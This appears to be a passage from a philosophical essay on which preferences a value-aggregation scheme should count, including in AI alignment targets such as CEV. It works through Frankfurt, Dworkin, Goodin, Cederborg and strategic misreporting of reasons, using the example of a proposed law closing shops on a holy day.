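Paul Benson objected to the test with the example of an 18-year-old student who does well at college and has plenty of friends, but feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that her worth depends on her appearance. Benson argues that she would not have resisted this idea even if she had noticed herself acquiring it, because it is so deeply ingrained that she would have used the industry's standards to judge how she acquired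 them. The same is true of religious upbringing, and the more thorough it is, the more easily the wants it produces meet the first requirement. The test then has to rely mainly on Christman's second requirement, which needs a list of the things that inhibit reflection.

Mele also points out that the third requirement covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Somebody could adopt a doctrine after careful thought, refuse to think about it again for thirty years, and still pass. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

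### Addicts who want their craving and addicts who don't

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, argues that a person takes responsibility for his character by identifying with some of his attitudes and rejecting others. What matters is how he manages himself now, "not the story of how we came to be" as we are. On this view, a desire does not automatically give him a reason to act, and he has to decide whether to accept it. Frankfurt imagines discovering in himself, out of nowhere, a desire to kill the son he loves. He would be horrified, and he denies that the desire would give him even a weak reason to do it.

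This father's desire to kill serves no further end, so it looks like a terminal want, and the filter as it stands gives no reason to reject it except that it conflicts with his love. Consistency doesn't establish which of the two should go, but an endorsement condition does, because he wants to love his son and is appalled by the desire to kill.

Frankfurt set out the vocabulary for this in a 1971 essay, which lecture notes from Pomona College summarise. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three drug addicts who all have the same craving.

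- The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and would try to restore it if it began to fade.
- The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win.

An endorsement condition counts the willing addict's want for the drug but excludes the unwilling addict's. It also excludes the wants of Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. This is awkward because Frankfurt classes small children as wantons, and nobody would want to ignore everything a four-year-old wants.

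The condition does help the man who followed Maimonides' advice and admitted that he would like a cheeseburger. Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, the man is content to keep his appetite but doesn't want to act on it. A condition about second-order volitions therefore reverses the original filter's results. It rejects his appetite, and it can count his restraint if he says that he wants the law to move him.

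### Why the devout pass so easily

Few people endorse their desires as thoroughly as the devout do. The believer wants to keep the holy day, is glad that he wants to, and would be alarmed if he stopped. For Frankfurt, caring about something includes wanting to go on wanting it and being ready to refresh the desire if it fades. Much religious practice has this purpose, including weekly services and prayers for a more willing heart. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* quotes Frankfurt on Martin Luther's words "Here I stand; I can do no other". Luther was able to do otherwise, but he couldn't bring himself to want to.

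A neighbour with no religion might like the quiet street on the holy day but be a little ashamed of supporting a law that stops other people from buying milk. When she runs out of milk herself she opposes the law, and she wishes she could make up her mind. If endorsement had to be wholehearted, the condition would favour dogma instead of keeping it out. It would count the believer's want and exclude hers, even though she is much more willing to listen to an argument.

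A weaker condition would reject only wants that people actively disown. Frankfurt says people usually accept their own motives by default, sometimes "in weary resignation", so the neighbour would pass. The condition would still exclude the unwilling addict's craving and the wants of a man who obeys his church out of fear and wishes he were braver, but it would exclude hardly any sincere believers. Frankfurt mentions the unusual case of someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. His want is very close to an obedience want, and he wholly endorses it.

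Critics of Frankfurt imagine a hypnotist who implants a desire together with the wish to have it. The victim is wholehearted about the desire and meets every condition on endorsement, but most people would hesitate to call it his own. If they are right to hesitate, whether a desire is someone's own depends partly on how it was formed.

### Everything has a cause

Judging wants by their history is difficult because every want has a history, and nobody chose all of their wants. People get their values from parents, schools and the language they speak, and before that from evolution. If coming from outside were enough to exclude a want, no wants would count.

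Frankfurt accepts that wants have such causes and thinks this doesn't matter. Causes beyond a person's control, or chance, might happen to give him exactly the will he wants. Frankfurt thinks people love being alive, presumably because of natural selection, and that this love gives them countless reasons for action without needing a reason itself. Scanlon similarly notes that a desire might belong to a person because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, rather than because they freely adopted it.

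Anyone who keeps a condition on how wants are formed must therefore specify which origins disqualify a want. They need to describe a process that an observer could recognise without knowing what it teaches. The most obvious candidates are processes that bypass a person's reason, suppress alternatives or punish doubt. They can't define indoctrination as whatever produces dogmatic wants, because they would have to identify the dogmatic wants first.

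### A closed sect, an open church and a conversion

Suppose three people want the shops closed on the holy day for its own sake, and all are glad they want this.

Amos grew up in a closed sect that ran its own school and forbade books and friends from outside. When he was ten, a boy in his class asked whether the holy day had to begin at dusk, and the elders made the boy eat alone for a month. Clare grew up in an open church. Her parents took her to services but also sent her to an ordinary school, and her minister enjoyed arguing with her. Ruth had no religion until she was 35. She read about several religions for a year, then joined a congregation after hearing its choir in the week of her father's funeral.

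| Believer | Did the want bypass reason? | Did anyone suppress alternatives? | Did anyone punish doubt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clare | Yes, at first | No | No |
| Ruth | Partly | No | Not before she joined |

The natural objection to the hypnotist is that hypnosis bypasses reason, but rejecting every want that began without reasoning would also exclude the wants of Amos, Clare, Ruth and the cellist. The objection seems to fit Amos, who could recite the rules before he understood them. Clare was singing hymns at three, when she was too young to be argued into a value. Ruth reasoned for a year, but it was music that finally moved her.

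The condition could instead exclude wants that come from an upbringing that left the person unable to assess them later. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, who grows up admiring his father, a sadistic tyrant, and comes to share his values. Wolf thinks JoJo is neither free nor responsible, because his childhood destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. This is plausible for JoJo, but to settle Amos's case this way, we would already have to know what he ought to be able to see. His critics will say he cannot appreciate an open life, while his elders will say Clare can no longer recognise holiness.

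A condition against suppressing alternatives excludes Amos's want but not those of the other two. It is harder to apply to a medieval villager who had never met anyone of another religion. He had as few alternatives as Amos, but nobody had hidden any from him. If a lack of alternatives is enough, the condition excludes most religious wants people have ever had and many secular ones. If only deliberate suppression counts, the condition treats Amos and the villager differently because of what other people intended. Either way, the lack can be temporary. If Amos worked in a city for two years and still loved the holy day, it would be odd to keep rejecting his want because of the books missing from his school.

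I think punishment for doubt is the best of the three candidates, because it affects what we can infer from a person's continuing to want something. If Amos would lose his family by ceasing to love the day, his continued love for it is weak evidence that he would love it without the threat. The same may now be true of Ruth if her congregation shuns people who leave and, after ten years, all her friends belong to it. She formed the want freely, but fear may now help sustain it, so the condition has to cover how a want persists as well as how it began.

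Still, this is only a reason to be unsure whether Amos's and Ruth's wants are their own. Amos may love the day as freely as Clare does. The elders gave him no say over his schooling, and excluding his want would penalise him for that by denying him a say over the shops too.

### The Deferential Wife

In 1973 Thomas Hill described a wife who raises the same problem, and feminist philosophers have argued about her for decades. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him.

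Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, stipulates that nobody threatens the Deferential Wife and that she isn't making the best of poor options. Many actual women defer because they would otherwise lose their income or reputation. Garnett compares such a woman to someone who gives her purse to a mugger. The injustice lies in the choices open to her, not in her values. The Deferential Wife's case is difficult because she would defer without any such pressure.

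Those who deny that she is autonomous disagree about why. Hill thought she failed to respect herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt argues that deference defines her sense of self, so she would still choose it if she had full information, reasoned well and could vividly imagine the consequences. This is a problem for theories of idealised preference, which rely on exactly these improvements. Marina Oshana bases her answer on a woman's circumstances rather than her state of mind. She describes a woman living under the Taliban who cannot earn a living, travel alone or decide how her daughters are educated, and who faces punishment for any show of independence. Oshana thinks this woman lacks autonomy even if she endorses her situation, because other people control her life.

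Andrea Westlund's answer comes closest to a test for dogmatism. In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), she argues that responsibility for oneself requires a disposition to hold oneself answerable to others. She later imagined two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is willing to consider criticism and respond to it, though it doesn't convince her, and Westlund counts only that woman as autonomous. This distinction is better than one between religious and secular wants, but it favours people who are confident in their beliefs. Someone who has thoroughly absorbed an oppressive doctrine may be very good at defending it, and a missionary can answer critics at length without any chance of changing his mind.

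On the other side, Marilyn Friedman holds that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms about marriage can be acting autonomously if those norms are what she really cares about. Friedman thinks she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms, but autonomous enough. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing it gives them. Narayan would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without coercion. Several philosophers add that it is disrespectful to overrule a competent woman's judgement of what matters in her own life.

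Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, observes that feminists' intuitions about such women differ, and proposes asking what the concept of autonomy is for. One purpose is to limit paternalism. If a woman cannot be autonomous under unjust conditions, others may most freely overrule the people who suffer most from injustice. Those people may also understand their situation better than the reformers do. Some of the veiled women Narayan describes depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly because of the women's visible purity, so closing it would leave them poorer.

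Garnett defines deference as treating another person's desires as weighty reasons, whatever those desires are. He argues that someone can choose a deferential life with full autonomy but will have less autonomy while living it, because another person rules her. He also doubts that any account of the true self could show that deference must be foreign to her, because people vary too much and deferential values may come from the same upbringing as all their other values.

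This division seems right to me, and it is useful for the filter. The wife's choice to live as she does can count as hers. But if the town asks her about the shops and she wants whatever her husband wants, counting her answer gives him a second vote, and ignoring it leaves her without one even though she has to shop there too. The interviewer could ask what she would want if her husband had no opinion, but she may have little to say.

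### Children and carp

A mother may also give up her sleep, money and career for someone else. Garnett distinguishes love from deference, and the mother's case shows the difference clearly, because she wants her son to be well, which often means refusing him what he wants. But her love may still fail the conditions on how a want was formed. It owes more to evolution than to reasoning, nobody presented her with alternatives to it, and her community would punish her if she said she wasn't sure she loved him.

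Requiring endorsement can also exclude wants that should count. A woman whose grown son has robbed her twice may wholeheartedly wish she could stop loving him. Frankfurt holds that love can have any cause and needs no reasons, so conditions on a want's history would not exclude her love. He also holds that love is a way of caring, and so includes wanting to go on loving. On that account, she either doesn't really love her son or is divided about wanting to go on. It seems more likely that she loves him and wholeheartedly wants to stop, and that it would be a mistake to filter out her love.

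Loyalty to a family custom is even more likely to be excluded, because people generally receive customs without choosing them. Children who eat carp every Christmas Eve have never known an alternative, and their grandmother disapproved if they complained. As adults they keep the custom, but they may never have asked themselves whether they want to want it. Frankfurt includes traditions among the things a person can love, and his undemanding standard of default acceptance would admit their desire to keep this one. The historical condition could admit it too if it ignored mild penalties, since people who reject the custom don't lose their families.

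But severity alone doesn't distinguish indoctrination from a decent upbringing. Parents who catch a boy tormenting the cat may punish him more harshly than any grandmother punishes complaints about fish, and they don't offer cruelty as an alternative. Most people would say they are teaching him to hate cruelty, not indoctrinating him. His parents might point out that he is free to ask why, and that the cat's cries give him an answer he can check. But Amos's elders could also have let the boy in his class ask why, and shown him the verse as the answer.

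## Limits on what a want may be about

A filter could ignore people's reasons and the history of their wants, and look only at what the wants are about. It would count what a person wants for his own life and be much stricter about what he wants for other people's lives. A rule about upbringing has trouble separating the boy who tormented the cat from the boy who questioned the holy day, but what they learn is easier to separate, since the first learns to leave an animal alone and the second learns to keep a holy day and, in time, to vote for a law that makes everybody else keep it.

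### Personal and external preferences

The best-known limit of this kind comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished personal from external preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to the entry "Preference" in *The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy*, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. For example, a man's wish to be rich is personal, and his wish that his neighbour be poor is external.

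More exactly, let (*s*, *t*) be an outcome in which *s* is everything the man does and gets, and *t* is everything other people do and get. If he ranks outcomes by *s* alone, all his preferences are personal. If he ever prefers (*s*, *t*₁) to (*s*, *t*₂), he has an external preference, because his own life is the same in both.

Dworkin wanted a utilitarian count to exclude external preferences, because they let some people count more than once. One of his examples is a scarce medicine. Suppose it is worth 10 to a black patient and 4 to a white patient who is less ill. Twenty healthy racists each want the white patient to have it, with a strength of 0.5. Their preferences raise his total to 14, so he gets the medicine although he needs it less.

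The strength of an external preference is also a poor guide to its importance. Sen and Williams, in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They deny that the second wish matters more just because it is stronger, since Mr A may have a right to decide what he reads but has no right to decide what she reads.

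Sen had used a similar pair in 1970 to prove that such rights can conflict with unanimous preference. Mr A would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B enjoy it. Ms B would most like Mr A to read it, since it might loosen him up, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each decides whether to read it, she reads it and he doesn't. Yet both would prefer that he read it instead of her. The conflict disappears if only personal preferences count, because she wants to read the book and he doesn't, so her reading it suits them both.

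### The believer's rest and his neighbours' shops

Under Dworkin's rule, the believer's wish to close his own shop on the holy day, go to services and stay at the table until dark counts because it is about his own life, but the rule excludes his wish that other people close their shops.

The wording of his want makes no difference. Whether he says he wants the shops closed for its own sake, because scripture commands it, or out of love for God, satisfying him means closing somebody else's shop. A want to obey scripture counts under the rule when scripture tells him to rest, but not when it tells him to make others rest. He therefore gains nothing by restating a command as a desire, and he doesn't need to restate it to keep the day himself. The brother who would like a cheeseburger but obeys his Father in heaven can also live as he has chosen without describing his obedience as a desire.

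Leaders lose power under this rule too. In the town where 1,000 people wanted only to do what their leader commanded, his order decided the result. Suppose that 300 of the 900 who wanted closure for reasons of their own work in shops and want the day off, while the other 600 want other people to observe the day. The rule counts the 300 workers against the 1,100 who want to shop. The leader's followers will stay at home if he tells them to, but open shops don't prevent that, so his order adds nothing to the case for closing them. (A right to refuse work on the holy day might satisfy the 300 as well.)

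The believer may restate his doctrine more subtly by saying he wants *to live* in a town that keeps the holy day, which sounds like a personal preference. Dworkin saw the same problem in racial segregation, where a white student's preference for white classmates is about his own company but depends on his views about who deserves to be there. According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, critics have doubted that anyone can draw a clear line between personal preferences and preferences about what other people should have.

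We can check the believer's claim by asking whether he would be just as upset by a shop opening on the far side of town, where he would never see or hear it. If so, his want is about what the shopkeeper does. If he minds only the delivery vans under his window, his complaint is about noise, and the council should weigh it like anyone else's. A grocer who wants to rest but would lose customers to a rival has a personal stake in the rival's closing, which also counts, but only as lost trade.

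Some wants don't divide at all. Suppose the believer values the four possible holy days as follows.

| | Other shops open | Other shops closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He works | 0 | 2 |
| He rests | 1 | 5 |

His own rest adds 1 if the other shops are open and 3 if they are closed, because he enjoys it more when everyone shares it. A filter meant to discard the value of his neighbours' rest therefore has no single value for his own rest to keep. Sen and Williams point out a related difficulty in removing antisocial preferences. The usual way of measuring utility requires a person's whole set of preferences to be consistent, and the preferences that remain may no longer be consistent enough to measure.

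### Harsanyi's exclusion and Goodin's laundry

The economist John Harsanyi sets a different limit in an essay in the same collection. He starts from people's idealised preferences, which he calls their "true" ones, and then removes the antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thinks our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, but the spiteful part of his personality does not.

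Harsanyi's exclusion works well against the people who told a survey that we should create hell if there is none, at least those who want it out of malice. It does little against the believer who wants a law closing shops on the day of rest, because he bears his neighbours no ill will and may sincerely think the rest will do them good. Harsanyi regretted that nobody had yet found a clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. He later favoured excluding all external preferences, which would remove the wish for a closing law but also many kind wishes for other people.

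Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), calls such exclusions "laundering preferences". He contrasts them with rights, which usually restrict the outcome of a decision. A constitution can let everyone's wishes count and then forbid certain results, for example by protecting a minority's freedom of worship. Goodin would exclude wishes to humiliate someone from the start, because he thinks a government that counts them has already insulted that person, even if a right then stops it from acting on them.

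His most interesting claim is that this needn't involve overruling anybody, since people's own wider preferences often justify it. He gives five grounds.

- People's choices may misrepresent their preferences, for example when they choose in ignorance.
- People may agree to give up meddling with others if others will give up meddling with them.
- They may have preferences they wish they didn't have.
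- Their other preferences may imply a commitment that they don't acknowledge. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt presumably has plans that require him to stay alive.
- Anyone who counts preferences out of sympathy for the people who have them cannot consistently use that sympathy to support cruelty. Goodin takes this ground from Harsanyi.

The fourth ground leads to an argument about sadists that Goodin adapts from Hegel's account of master and slave. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because people recognise that a man has dignity. If public policy treated his victims as animals, as he demands, he would lose that enjoyment. His private pleasure therefore depends on the public respect for others that he claims to oppose, so officials serve his deeper preference by ignoring his demand. This may be true of some sadists, but not of Gibbard's Caligula, who simply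 wants people to suffer, whether or not anyone recognises their dignity.

A similar argument is stronger against some believers. If a believer wants his neighbours to honour God, a law closing the shops doesn't satisfy his desire, because a baker who stays at home for fear of a fine is not honouring God. Many religious people have opposed compulsory observance for this reason. The argument doesn't apply to a believer who thinks that God wants the streets quiet whatever people's motives are.

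The agreement to stop meddling appeals to anyone who might one day be in the minority. The believer gives up the law he wants, and in return the town's atheists can't ban his services and another congregation can't close his shop on its own holy day. But in a town where nine people in ten share his faith, he gives up a law he could get in return for protection he will never need. Goodin concedes that only moral principle can explain why a majority would protect a minority whose restraint it will never need.

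Goodin also thinks people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, and that concern for the community became more important as the discussion went on. This kind of laundering is attractive in a dispute about a road. But it removes selfish preferences and leaves people's views about how everyone should live, whereas Dworkin's rule does the reverse. The believer who votes for the closing law, though he would make more money with his shop open, has already laundered his preferences in Goodin's sense. What Goodin calls "principled malevolence" also survives, and Hare's fanatic has plenty of it. Goodin allows that a more thorough laundering may need ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences.

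### Respecting someone who would never retaliate

In the 2010 debate about whose wishes CEV should include, Yudkowsky suggested filtering people's extrapolated wishes without excluding any of the people. His test is whether your volition would take into account the volition of a human being who would unconditionally take yours into account. He meant it to remove extrapolations that end up perfectly selfish or whose values are frozen regardless of what anyone else thinks.

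Because the partner helps "unconditionally", the test can distinguish a calculating egoist from someone who cares about the partner. Suppose two people can each help or exploit the other. If both help, each gets 3. If one exploits a helper, the exploiter gets 5 and the helper gets 0. An egoist may help a partner who would otherwise punish him, but Yudkowsky's imagined partner helps whatever happens, so the egoist takes the 5 and fails the test. Someone who cares about the partner adds the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to his own. He gets 3 + 3*w* from helping and 5 from exploiting, so he helps if *w* is greater than 2/3.

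Yudkowsky did not say how large the weight should be, though much depends on it. A believer who thinks unbelievers' wishes are worth nothing, however considerate those unbelievers are towards him, fails the test if the required weight is anything above zero. The believer with the closing law probably passes, because he would listen to a considerate neighbour and might exempt the pharmacy, but he could still vote to close everything else. The test therefore removes contempt for other people's wishes much more reliably than it removes demands on those people.

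The test might also remove values worth keeping. A woman who hates cruelty may refuse to give any weight to a torturer's wish to torture, even if he is perfectly considerate towards her, and no one else's opinion would change her mind. If the test judges her volition as a whole, she can pass by respecting his other wishes. But if it judges each part separately, as Yudkowsky's later remarks in the same debate suggest, her hatred of cruelty looks like one of the frozen values and might be removed.

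Yudkowsky called the proposal "something of a hack". He thought many people might be selfish or immovable even after reflecting as well as anybody could, and that only a decision based on values could then rule them out. Gibbard's Caligula is such a person. So the test doesn't correct a mistake in Caligula's reasoning, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it did.

### How wanting to do harm becomes bargaining power

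Harmful external preferences can distort the result even if nobody ever carries them out. Cederborg shows how in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay about what goals to give a powerful AI. The essay discusses Parliamentarian CEV, a version of CEV in which a delegate represents each person's extrapolated wishes. The delegates bargain assuming that a lottery will settle any vote. This is supposed to protect minorities, because if a large group ignores a small one, the small group can vote for whatever it likes best and has some chance of winning.

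The arrangement also rewards people for wanting terrible things. Cederborg imagines Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. Suppose there are ten people, and if they fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide everything. An ordinary person values her own plan at 100 and each of the other eight ordinary people's plans at 80. She values Bill's plan at −*H*, where *H* measures how much he would hurt her. Without an agreement, she can expect

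0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 − 0.1 × *H* = 74 − 0.1*H*.

If Bill wants only to annoy people and *H* is 40, she can expect 70 and will refuse any deal worth less. If he wants to torture them and *H* is 1,000, she can expect −26, so she would accept a miserable compromise to keep his plan out of the lottery. He gets more influence simply because he wants something worse, and he doesn't need to bluff or even threaten her to get it.

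Cederborg considers two repairs. One allows delegates to vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards. Among billions of people, some will count it as a loss if heretics go unpunished and others if heretics are punished, so no option would be allowed, not even doing nothing. The other repair removes the lottery, and with it Bill's advantage, but a united majority of 51 per cent could then have the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, even if the majority only mildly preferred this.

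Adding up utilities can give too much power to someone who cares only about a rare outcome. Cederborg examines a proposal that rescales each person's utility function to the same variance, to stop anyone from gaining influence by using large numbers. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes. An ordinary person gives half of them 1 and the other half 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and, after rescaling, a good outcome beats a bad one by 2. Bob gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. His standard deviation is about 0.001, so after rescaling his favourite beats every other outcome by about 1,000. He can outvote nearly 500 ordinary people, and his power would grow if there were more possible outcomes. A believer who cares only about complying with a doctrine has the same kind of utility function as Bob if almost no possible world complies with it.

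Cederborg thinks these problems arise because all these designs let a group decide what an AI will want for each person, while giving that person almost no say. He proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to that person. He considers this necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everybody else would prefer him not to. They agree about everything else, nobody cares about autonomy in general, and an AI could remove the liking without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that gives him real influence over preferences about him would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no design can both do what the group wants and give each person this influence. A designer who gives people this influence, as he proposes, has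 therefore given up the idea of carrying out humanity's collective will.

The same remedy protects the baker from the believer. It becomes awkward when the preference is about a man who intends to commit murder, because his intended victims' wish that somebody stop him is also about him. They have a personal preference to stay alive, and a sensible rule would let that prevail over his influence. A stranger who wants him stopped has only an external preference.

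### Constraints that no wish can lift

Another approach leaves people's wants as they are and limits what an AI may do about them. In Goodin's terms, this is closer to a right than to laundering. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that an AI should aim at competence within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If it can't help a user without breaking a constraint, it should refuse. They accept that people's values legitimately differ in many ways and want AI systems to adapt to those differences, but only within these constraints.

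The floor applies to idealised wishes as well as actual ones. If an AI following CEV worked out that humanity, fully informed and thinking clearly, would approve of some kindly deceptions, it would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this because they refuse to let "even extrapolated wanting" override the constraints. An AI built their way could help the believer write a persuasive leaflet about the holy day, but it could not forge a health notice to close the bakery, however purely he wanted it closed.

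They respond to the complaint that their floor is itself a product of Western culture by saying that every defence comes from some tradition, but each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably and evenly officials apply rules, whereas views about gender roles have no such benchmark.

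This distinction is reasonable, but it sets a very low minimum standard. A law that closes every shop in town on the holy day is compatible with all four requirements if it is openly announced and evenly enforced. A law that segregates castes seems to be compatible with them too, because Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness by how officials apply a rule, regardless of the rule's content. They clearly want to keep AI systems from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. To do that, they need a further constraint on how people may treat one another, which no external benchmark of the kind they describe will provide.

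### What happens to love, justice and cats

The most serious objection to ignoring external preferences is that they include much of what is best in people. All five wants that a good filter keeps are partly about the lives of others.

| Want | Part about the person's own life | Part about other lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Love of one's child | To see him often | That he is well, even far away |
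| A promise to a dead friend | To plant the roses | That somebody tends them later |
| Devotion to music | To play Bach | That people still play Bach in a century |
| Loyalty to a family custom | To eat carp at Christmas | That the grandchildren go on doing it |
| Hatred of cruelty | Not to be cruel | That nobody else is cruel either |

The mother who died pushing her son out of the path of a truck was not acting on a personal preference. A filter that kept only personal preferences would count her wish to see her son but discard her wish that he live. It would also reject both the believer and the neighbour who wanted the shops closed so that shop workers could be with their children, although the justification filter had accepted the neighbour.

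Dworkin's supporters can answer that these people lose less than they seem to. The son's own wish to live counts in full, and the shop workers can ask for a day off themselves. If the mother's wish counted as well, a much-loved child would outweigh an orphan who needed the same medicine. Dworkin later made this point with an imaginary woman called Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count twice. Equality requires ignoring that wish, even though the admirers mean well.

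That answer works only for those whose own wishes are counted. CEV counts only the wishes of living people, so the cat and people who will be born in a hundred years depend on what living people want for them. If a filter removes those wants, the cat loses the protection it gets from people's hatred of cruelty.

Some writers are even stricter than Dworkin. Ng, an economist, argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for one another's welfare, benevolent or malicious, when it doesn't affect how they feel. On this view, a woman's distress at a stranger's hunger counts because it is part of her own welfare, but her calm conviction that someone should feed him does not. A rule that excluded only this kind of concern would still count the pleasure a sadist gets from watching someone suffer.

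### Keeping only the kind ones

Most people would rather keep kind external preferences and exclude cruel ones. Cederborg has suggested such a rule for a modified Parliamentarian CEV. It would count a preference about another person only if it is a form of concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The rule would keep the mother's love for her son and the neighbour's concern for the shop workers.

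But the believer can say that he wants the shops closed for his neighbours' own good, and he may well mean it, as inquisitors often did. If he decides what is good for them, he passes the test just by replacing "for its own sake" with "for your sake". If the neighbours decide, he fails, but so does a father who wants his grown daughter to leave a violent husband she won't give up. If the designers decide, they could exclude the believer and keep the father, but only by using a theory of what makes a life go well.

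A formal rule might separate malice from kindness without such a theory by excluding every preference that refers negatively to other people's preferences, as malice does. Sen and Williams reply that this rule would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. It would exclude hatred of cruelty, which is hostile to what cruel people want, and many wishes for justice, which include the wish that someone lose what he hoped to keep.

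They conclude that Harsanyi's motive for the exclusion is "a simple moral one" and that no purely formal constraint could capture it. They also see no natural limit to the exclusions. If utilitarians discount preferences that come from confused thinking, and think that rival moral views come from it too, they will end up ignoring everybody who isn't a utilitarian.

Dworkin openly relied on the moral premise that government must treat citizens with equal concern and respect. A filter based on that premise can exclude the desire for the closing law whether the believer is a liar, a convert or a careful philosopher. The premise has much to recommend it, and many believers accept it. Another believer may answer, without contradicting himself, that his neighbours' lives belong to God before they belong to his neighbours. Anyone who uses the filter to reject his want is judging that his answer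 is wrong, not that he reasoned badly.

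## Misreporting reasons when the count depends on them

Dworkin's rule excludes the believer's wish for a closing law no matter how he explains it, so he has nothing to gain by explaining it falsely. The justification filter counts or discards the same wish depending on his explanation. If he cares about the law and knows how the filter works, he has a motive to give an explanation that the filter will accept.

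### A hundred voters

Suppose a town of 100 voters decides by majority whether to close the shops on the holy day. Each voter reports a preference and a reason, and the town counts the preference only if the filter accepts the reason. Forty-five voters want the shops open, all for reasons the filter accepts. Of the 55 who want them closed, 15 have reasons the filter accepts, and the other 40 want closure only because scripture commands it.

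| How many of the 40 restate the command as a want | Votes for closing | Votes for opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 45 |
| 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 31 | 46 | 45 |
| All 40 | 55 | 45 |

If all 40 are candid, the shops stay open although most of the town wants them closed. If 31 restate, closure wins by one vote. If everyone restates, the result is the same as without a filter.

A believer who cares only about what the law will be cannot get a worse result by restating his doctrine as a desire. A candid report adds nothing to either side, while a restated one adds a vote to his own. That vote matters only if the other counted votes are tied or his side is one behind.

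The result also depends heavily on how candid the believers are. If each of the 40 restates with probability 0.7, independently of the others, closure wins about 20 per cent of the time. At 0.8 it wins 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.9 more than 99 per cent. Two towns that want the same things could therefore adopt opposite laws because people in one are slightly more scrupulous. In practice believers would not act independently, since an elder who had read the rules could explain after a service which sentence to use. The filter would mostly exclude the preferences of believers who had no such elder, or who were too honest to take his advice.

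### Two people who want the same law

No procedure, however clever, can fix this if it relies only on what people report. A procedure is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by reporting falsely. Suppose the hundredth voter is either Ida, who loves the holy day for its own sake, or Otto, who obeys scripture. They rank all possible outcomes in the same order and differ only in their reasons.

1. Hold the other 99 reports fixed. Let *x* be the outcome if the procedure receives Ida's true report, and *y* the outcome if it receives Otto's.
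2. Ida could send Otto's report and get *y*. If she cannot gain by this, she finds *x* at least as good as *y*.
3. Otto could send Ida's report and get *x*. If he cannot gain by this, he finds *y* at least as good as *x*.
4. They rank outcomes alike, so both of them find *x* and *y* equally good.

An incentive-compatible procedure can therefore treat their reports differently only where neither of them cares about the difference. It could print their reasons in the minutes if neither minds, but it can't count Ida's vote and discard Otto's, because in a tight election this would decide whether the shops close. Adding lotteries, fees or fines for certain answers doesn't help, since *x* and *y* can include all of these. Economists have long known the general point. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, observe that if people's preferences are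 the same in two situations, virtually no procedure can guarantee a different outcome in each.

Some differences in reasons produce different rankings. If Otto wants to do whatever scripture commands, he would most like a law that closes the shops for as long as scripture requires it, while Ida would prefer one that closes them regardless. The town could put both laws on the ballot and learn something about people's reasons from their choices. But if Otto knew that the town would discard all votes for the first law, he would vote for the second. He thinks scholars are very unlikely to revise the verse, so the second law is almost as good for him, and voting for it is much better than having no vote. The town can therefore get Otto to reveal his reason by offering a law he likes better, but not if he expects the town to use that reason against him.

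### Lying about preferences

The best-known theorem about dishonest voting concerns voters who misreport their preferences rather than their reasons. Gibbard (1973) proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Suppose that a voting rule leaves nothing to chance, that at least three options can win, and that voters may rank the options in any order. Then either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a result he prefers by misreporting his ranking. For example, suppose the town is choosing whether to close its shops for a full day, a half day or not at all. A believer who wants the full day but sees that it has no chance may vote for the half day to stop the shops from opening all day.

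Otto, by contrast, says truthfully that he wants the shops closed and misreports only why. The theorem doesn't apply to his town anyway, because the town has just two options. In a simple majority vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one he likes less. The filter therefore creates an incentive to lie that the vote wouldn't otherwise have.

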